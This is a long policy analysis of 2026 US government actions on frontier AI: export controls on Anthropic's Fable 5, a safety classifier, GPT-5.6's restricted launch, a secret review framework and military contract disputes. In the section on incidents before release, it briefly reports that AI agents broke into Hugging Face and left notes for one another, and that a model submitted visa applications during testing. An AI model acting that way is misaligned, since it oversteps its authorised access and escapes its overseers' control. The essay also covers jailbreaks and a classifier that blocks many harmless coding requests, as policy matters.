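Amazon is an investor in Anthropic as well as its supplier, reseller and competitor. It has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Estimates based on Amazon's public filings put its stake in the mid-to-high teens as a percentage, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and calls Amazon Web Services its primary training and cloud provider. Amazon also resells Claude to businesses through its Bedrock platform, while developing competing AI models, including the Nova family.

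These interests conflict. If Amazon owns 15% of Anthropic, a 1% fall in Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would cost Amazon about $1.4 billion on paper. The suspension also took Fable 5 off Amazon's cloud. But some customers might switch to Amazon's models if Anthropic were weaker, and Amazon, as a large government contractor, has reason to be helpful when officials ask about security.

There is no good evidence that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable, while Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the jailbreak on a call about an unrelated topic. Both accounts could be true if the government's request came before the call. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, which suggests he was not singling out Anthropic. Amazon says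 only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

The other companies that called have not been named. If they included Anthropic's direct rivals, the rivals' calls would deserve more suspicion than Amazon's, because those companies may have had no investment in Anthropic to lose.

### The legal basis

Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule or a comment period. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

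Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal authorities Lutnick relied on. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The military-intelligence rule, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

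#### Whether a model is controlled technology

Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks a model's weights fit this definition best. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration had written a rule to control the weights of some models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. In any case, Anthropic's customers never receive the weights.

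Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might count as technology instead, for example if they contained information needed to build attack software. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention individual answers. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick did not name any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he could not take its wording into account.

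#### Whether remote access is an export

US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Under the directive, Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Seattle use Fable 5 to correct code, just as if it had sent the model to Canada. The licence was required even though the programmer would receive only an answer and the weights would stay on a server.

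In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, however, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS needs new authority, although lawmakers sometimes pass bills to confirm powers an agency may already have.

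The government's best reply is that remote access can leak some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that export rules do not treat giving a foreign national object code, the form of a program that computers run, as a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can, with much effort, recover source code from it. The comparison is fair under the rules but understates the practical problem, because Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories distil its models.

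#### Whether the ban was too broad

The military-intelligence rule applies to certain countries, but the directive covered nearly every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says a worldwide requirement on those grounds is unprecedented. The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and also saw a possible conflict with the First Amendment's protection of published code.

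#### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable 5 into its legal software, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. Its developers in Canada had lost access. The company argued that no existing export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and asked the judge to vacate the directive. It called the harm to its business "existential" in the complaint, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

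Anthropic was still negotiating and distanced itself from the suit. When Bloomberg asked about it, the company said it was "grateful to the administration", according to Gizmodo.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, its lawyers reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the suit produced no ruling on whether remote access to a model is an export. Commerce can use the same theory again, and the next company will have to choose between negotiating and suing, which may take longer than the suspension itself.

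### The new classifier and its cost to users

Anthropic's most concrete concession was a new classifier, which it trained while working with the government. The classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users see a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase in its announcement.

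Even a small increase in the rate of wrongly blocked requests can affect many people, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests use the reported technique, and the new classifier blocks 99 of them. If it also blocks an extra 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, it will interrupt about 5,000 of them, or roughly 50 for each use of the technique that it stops. These numbers are invented, but under most realistic assumptions the extra harmless requests blocked would far outnumber the harmful ones.

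The classifier's benefit depends on whether Anthropic or officials were right about the jailbreak. Anthropic found that several models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic was right, the classifier moves many of these requests from Fable to another model that can answer them, although Opus has its own safeguards and may refuse. If the technique could have unlocked more of Fable's abilities, as officials believed, the benefit is greater.

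Days after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it restricted more coding tasks than before, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to improve the classifier.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related switches to a weaker model. The update did not cover cybersecurity. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still warns of "high fallback rates" on routine security work with Fable 5 and its successors. The page's billing rules also suggest that false alarms remain a problem in cybersecurity. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, but only in the categories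 where false alarms are rarest, which do not include cybersecurity.

Security professionals bear much of this burden because their legitimate work looks most like an attack. They can apply for a verification programme that loosens the restrictions on Opus models.

### The four commitments

Anthropic published its four commitments on June 30. It described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals but did not say which were which. The table divides them roughly, based on Anthropic's earlier practice. The last column lists the closest of the three promises that Lutnick recorded in his letter of the same day. Legion's lawyers quote the letter in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

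| Commitment | Earlier practice | What Anthropic added | Closest promise in Lutnick's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Government testing of models before release | Expanded access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers | Work with the government on protocols and standards for releases |
| Information sharing | Published reports on misuse | Advance copies of those reports, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, new safeguards for independent testing, and a role in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws | Detect and address security risks; report malicious activity |
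| Joint research | Some joint work on AI security | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power | None |
| Common industry bar | Talks with officials about the June 2 order | Evaluations and tools for a shared voluntary standard | Work with the government on protocols and standards for releases |

Early access was the least new of the four. Anthropic had been giving the government its models since 2024, and officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The clearinghouse role was new, because Trump had ordered the creation of the clearinghouse only that month. The computing power may be the most expensive for Anthropic, but the company did not say how much it would provide.

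The common industry standard also served Anthropic's interests, since it could put the same burden on rivals. Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It had begun drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which could make similar disputes easier to settle.

Anthropic's announcement set no deadlines, minimum testing periods or penalties. The government can enforce the commitments through the terms of Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to consider a new licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or if "circumstances change". Anthropic could therefore lose access to its foreign customers even if it kept every commitment. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

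The threat is credible because Commerce has already carried it out once, but it rests on the legal theory that Legion challenged and no court has tested. A promise with no matching term in the letter, such as the one on computing power, is even harder to enforce. Commerce could treat a shortfall as a change in circumstances, but it would have to explain how an unspecified amount of computing power relates to foreign military intelligence.

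Anthropic had already supported, in principle, most of what it conceded. Days before the directive, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block models that outside assessments found unacceptably risky. He had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, which he did not get. Bove suggests that Anthropic's planned stock market listing gave it a further reason to settle.

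### Caution, retaliation or licensing

Caution is a reasonable explanation for the first phone calls. Several companies had raised concerns about a model with serious hacking abilities, and officials could not have known within a day how far the jailbreak technique reached. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official also told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was "hardened", perhaps within weeks. That would justify a delay even if the jailbreak was trivial. But the government had known about the launch and let it go ahead, and when Lutnick lifted the controls, he tied his decision to Anthropic's promises.

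Caution also doesn't explain why officials chose an export rule. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of both a trusted process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies when testers find a problem. Sincerely worried officials could still have used a rule that fit poorly because they had nothing better.

Some people saw the directive as revenge. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and Sacks had accused the company in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators. Fortune reported that two days after the directive, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated by posting that every passing day showed his department had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks denied that the directive was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

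Hegseth's post shows that he was pleased, but it is limited evidence that the directive was meant to punish Anthropic, since the directive came from a different department after a warning from an Anthropic investor. A government that mainly wanted to punish the company would also have had little reason to settle within three weeks, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Hostility may still have made officials less patient. They told Fox Business that their dealings with Anthropic had created a lack of trust, and Lutnick addressed his first letter to Amodei but the later ones to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer.

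The evidence is strongest for arbitrary licensing, which describes what the government did but not why. Without a published standard, Commerce stopped the sale of a model, then let it return after private talks. Transformer argues that this amounted to a licensing regime of the worst kind, because the decision came after the launch and followed no formal test. An administration official all but confirmed that it was a licensing regime when he told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration.

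That uncertainty has outlasted the suspension. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Other American developers may be harmed too. An industry source cited in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* expected foreign customers to find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could cut off their access.

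Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, thought the directive might be a one-off. But on June 26, the day Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

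## The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 and the unpublished review framework

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6, its most capable family of models, to everyone on June 26, 2026, but only about 20 companies got access that day. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. No law required OpenAI to agree, and officials were still writing the review framework that President Trump had ordered on June 2. They finished the framework by August 1 but have not published it, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who attended briefings.

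### The request to OpenAI

The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios said the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 24 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

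OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month, since before the directive against Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI described the process more mildly in public, telling Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The two descriptions may amount to the same thing, since OpenAI hoped for a wider release within weeks and could hardly ignore the feedback.

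The limit applied to all three models in the family: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had found stronger hacking skills in all three but judged Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Firefox browser and on Chromium, the code behind Chrome, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a full working attack by itself. Sol therefore fell below "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety policy.

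In its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI argued that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company accepted the limit as the best route to a broad release. But it also cited uncertainty about Sol's abilities as a reason for a "phased release", so it saw some value in starting small. Its complaint was probably more about how small the group was and who chose it than about limiting the release at first.

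### Thirteen days of limited access

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI also said it had received a green light. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9.

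Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were. The changes may have strengthened safeguards or only adjusted the rollout, so it is hard to tell whether the delay made the model safer.

The restricted launch lasted 13 days, and the suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18. If each model earned $5 million a day more than the older models that customers could still use, the delay would have cost OpenAI $65 million, minus whatever the first 20 companies paid, and the suspension would have cost Anthropic $90 million. By this measure, cooperating saved OpenAI only a modest amount. OpenAI benefited more from avoiding disruption, because nobody depended on GPT-5.6 yet. Anthropic had to switch off a product that customers had already built into their software, and it negotiated under threat of criminal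 penalties.

OpenAI's cooperation did not give it a head start on Anthropic. Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on the same day that about 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6. The public regained access to Fable 5 eight days before it got access to GPT-5.6.

The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives at frontier companies told Politico the improvised process did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, called it "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That now looks exaggerated, since both companies' models reached the public within two weeks of his remark. The executives also complained that companies were afraid to press the White House for clear rules in case it responded with export controls, and this complaint has held up better.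 If so, officials were probably hearing fewer objections than the companies had.

### What the framework contains

The government has confirmed little about the framework. An official said in early August that it was complete. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government disclosed in a lawsuit in October that it had a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

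Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* say that companies sent back "red lines", or proposed edits. These companies had a chance to shape the rules, but neither article describes the edits, so it is unclear how much the companies changed the rules.

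On August 4 the White House presented the final version of the review framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The details below come from unnamed people who attended these meetings or heard about them. They say attendees could not scan or photograph the document and have relied on memory since, so some of the wording may be wrong.

#### Which models it covers

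A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to several people cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. Closed-source here means that the developer does not release the model's weights. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one source summed up the government's message to developers as "you know what I mean".

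Companies that know the order's classified cyber threshold can compare their models with it, so the definition may be less vague in practice for them than for companies that have only the loose wording. "National security risk" could also cover biological or chemical weapons, which the order's cyber benchmark does not measure.

#### How the review works

The framework keeps the order's review window of up to 30 days. Officials reportedly encouraged developers to submit versions as close to the finished product as possible. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more useful, because later training can change what a model can do. But it also means developers have less of their own testing left to do during the review, so the review may delay the launch more.

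During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from several agencies would take part. Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" but does not specify whose employees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) seems to interpret the phrase as meaning the developer's own staff. That would burden AI companies heavily, because they use their unreleased models for their own work. But the limit may apply only to government employees, which fits the order better because it asked for rules on insider risk and confidentiality for the period when the government has access.

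#### Incidents before release

The framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world harm caused by an unreleased model. This gap became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another. A review limited to the 30 days before launch could easily miss an incident like this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

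The administration later addressed part of the problem outside the framework. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October, Trump's new AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately, after an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The planned reporting system would warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks, but not necessarily the public.

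### The exemption for open models

Politico also reported that the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios' sources say the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models once they are released.

The exemption is odd on safety grounds. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and add a safeguard, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities.

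The better argument for the exemption is that many of the strongest open models come from China, and a voluntary American scheme could not reach them. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Restricting their use in the United States would require other measures, such as procurement rules. If the framework had covered open models, American developers would have faced a review that their Chinese competitors could ignore.

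Even so, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-model companies a "boost". They can release a model as soon as it is ready, while an American company with a closed model may wait a month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

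The exemption spares American open-model developers the delay, but they may lose customers who prefer a model the government has examined. Nolan reports that some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

### How secrecy affects competition

A company that knows the rules can plan its launch around them. Suppose two developers both want to release a closed frontier model on October 1. The first attended the August meeting and gives the government its model on September 1. The second was not invited and learns on September 20 that its model is probably covered. If both allow the full 30 days, the first launches on time and the second on October 20, even though officials treat the two models identically.

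The early notice is also useful for sales. A large developer can tell a bank when to expect a new model and what sort of government review it will have had, while a smaller one has to guess. If officials choose trusted partners from companies they already know, the large developer's customers may get access sooner.

Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. Developers catching up with the frontier are at greatest risk, because they may cross the threshold without knowing where it is. The June order lets them ask for a determination while a model is still in development, but they first need to suspect that it might be covered.

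The evidence that the secrecy reflects regulatory capture is mixed. Three leading developers commented on the draft, and smaller companies did not get the same chance. But the exemption for open models helps some of those developers' competitors. If the leading companies wanted the framework to raise rivals' costs, it served them poorly, unless government review turns out to be a strong selling point.

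### The dispute over publication

On September 9, a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories from the left, such as Public Citizen, and from the free-market right, such as Americans for Prosperity. They argue that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and enable regulatory capture. They also want Congress to see it before legislating on frontier AI. But they accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

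The White House has offered little public justification for keeping the framework private. When Axios asked in August, an official said, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", but did not explain what harm publishing it would do. The official added that the administration was talking to many more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The case for classifying the thresholds is stronger. A published test could show foreign governments which hacking methods American agencies know about and which ones they can't detect. Developers could also train a model to score just below the line without making it much safer. These reasons justify keeping test questions and scores secret. The government could still publish how long a review takes, how it chooses trusted partners and how a company can contest a decision without revealing the benchmark.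 The coalition's request is compatible with publishing these procedures while keeping the questions and scores secret.

The administration has so far refused to publish even part of the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1, as it recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and said it could not separate out any part for release. It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

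The government cited three exemptions for the framework itself. One covers classified information, although the official's August remark had implied that the framework was unclassified. Another covers certain privileged communications within the government, such as advice on a pending decision. It fits poorly with a finished document that officials had shown to several companies. Some passages may be classified, but the August 4 meeting makes it less likely that the whole framework has to be secret.

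### American and British testing

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute had been testing leading companies' models before release, with the companies' consent, and it can find problems that American testers miss.

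A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". But the British institute had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before that model launched in June, so if the policy existed then, it left time for British testing before release.

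Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to some American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to expand access to partners in the US and abroad. Politico inferred that Anthropic had agreed to the request, and the company declined to comment. However, limiting the model to American organisations would have excluded the British institute anyway, so the request may not have been decisive.

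Anthropic had good reason to put Washington first. The Commerce Department had taken two of its models off the market in June, while the British institute relied on voluntary access, so disappointing the British government was much less risky.

The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Developers could again give the British institute early access without defying the administration. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented, so the reasons for the change are unclear. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published two days after the Telegraph report, still lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

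### Launches since August

The senior official's remark about "every new frontier model" suggests that American review had become routine by September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new models were already moving through the secret process. Mythos 5.1 is the clearest example of a launch under the new arrangements. Anthropic's announcement shows that it was coordinating with the government over who could use the model, as it had with Mythos 5. The announcement does not show what tests the government ran or whether the review took the full 30 days.

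OpenAI's Astra would be a harder test of the framework than Sol because it was the first of the company's models to reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. OpenAI had released Astra by early September, and the launch increased the pressure on the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what the government expected OpenAI to do before releasing a model of this kind.

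Since then, the administration has given much of the work on AI policy to its task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The group adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15 and has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group also commissioned a report on AI risks at that meeting but did not discuss any new laws or rules. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November discussion about getting critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks. The task force may change or replace the framework before the public has seen it.

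### Is it de facto licensing?

Critics from several political camps call the arrangement de facto licensing. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute uses the phrase, as does the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The White House insists that companies take part voluntarily. Five features of an ordinary licence help to test the critics' description.

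| Feature | GPT-5.6 launch | August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The White House made a request and says no permission was necessary | An executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement |
| Criteria | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source | Loose terms and a classified cyber threshold |
| Decision | A reported green light, which the White House denies giving | The NSA director decides which models count as covered; no reported power to refuse a release |
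| Penalty | None stated, but Commerce had just used export controls against Anthropic | None reported; Commerce keeps its export-control powers |
| Appeal | None known | None in the order |

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when it was ready to launch, officials approved the model's first customers, and OpenAI opened it to everyone after what it called a green light. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The executives' fear of retaliation supports this. But OpenAI began showing officials the model before the directive, so the threat can't explain all of its cooperation.

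The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof of an involuntary approval system, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. The author deserves credit for the prediction, but most of the critics rely on the same two events in June, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

Published criteria, clear legal authority and a way to appeal protect an applicant, and the launch had none of them. Heath argued in Just Security that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. An informal request avoids that problem because it gives a company no order to challenge, but it also leaves the company without a permission to rely on. If Commerce had imposed export controls on GPT-5.6 on July 10, OpenAI could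 not have cited a licence, and the White House had already denied granting one.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how officials handled GPT-5.6, although a real licence would have given OpenAI more protection. The phrase is harder to apply to the August framework, because there is no public account of officials using it to refuse a release. If a developer launched a covered model without offering it for review and the government took no action, the White House's claim that the framework is voluntary would be much easier to believe.

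## Anthropic, OpenAI and the terms of military contracts

In February 2026, four months before the export-control directive, Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use Claude for every lawful purpose. It wanted to keep two limits in its contracts, on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The department could have bought from another company, but it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that Congress created to guard against threats such as sabotage, and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night.

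### What the two sides wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute with the defence department. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could choose and attack a target without a human decision. The department accepted these terms for two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

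That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that better models might remove. His objection to surveillance was that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an analyst has time to read the public posts of only a few people, but a model could read everyone's, and a more reliable model would make this problem worse.

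Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. If so, the prohibitions would have barely restricted the department. But the two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance" and "autonomous", and a contract can remain in force after the officials who explain it have left. Anthropic complained that the department's last offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

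Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

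### The case for leaving limits to the law

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His language was overheated, but the argument behind it is strong. Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what the military may do, and voters can replace the politicians among them but not Anthropic's executives. If the military needed a supplier's consent for lawful operations, private companies would be making defence policy, and people who like Anthropic's limits might not like another supplier's.

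Limits set by each supplier are also hard to apply in practice, because a military system may combine software from several companies and officers could not easily plan around a different definition of "autonomous" in each contract. Under Secretary of War Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. During a missile attack, such a call would take up valuable minutes even if the company always agreed.

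Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This answers much of the argument about democratic control, since a company cannot veto an operation that the military can carry out with another supplier's product. The government's argument is a good reason to end a contract with Anthropic, but it does not explain why a company with no role in military operations should have to stop using Claude.

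### What the designation does

President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that made boots for the army from using Claude in its payroll office. The government later conceded in Lin's court that no statute authorised such a broad ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

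The formal designation followed on March 3 and was narrower. Hegseth used two laws that let him exclude a supplier from certain government technology contracts, including as a subcontractor. The department then told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts.

Removing Claude can involve more than cancelling a subscription, because a contractor's products may already contain work done with Anthropic's models. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on such products. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions. One partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

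A consumer or ordinary business that dislikes a company's terms can take its own business elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also affect what other customers bought. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, but the designation made refusing the Pentagon's terms far more expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least ten times the maximum value of the two-year contract.

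Anthropic made the estimate while suing over the damage, and the estimate assumes that the broad measures stayed in force. Lin blocked them on March 26. The government cited Anthropic's later growth as evidence that the stigma had done little harm, but Lin thought figures from after her injunction were weak evidence.

### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman announced late on February 27 that the department would use OpenAI's models on its classified network. He said the agreement included human oversight of lethal force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* differs in an important way from the conditions Anthropic had just lost its contract over, although the terms Altman described sound similar.

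| Term | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two prohibited whether or not they are lawful | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
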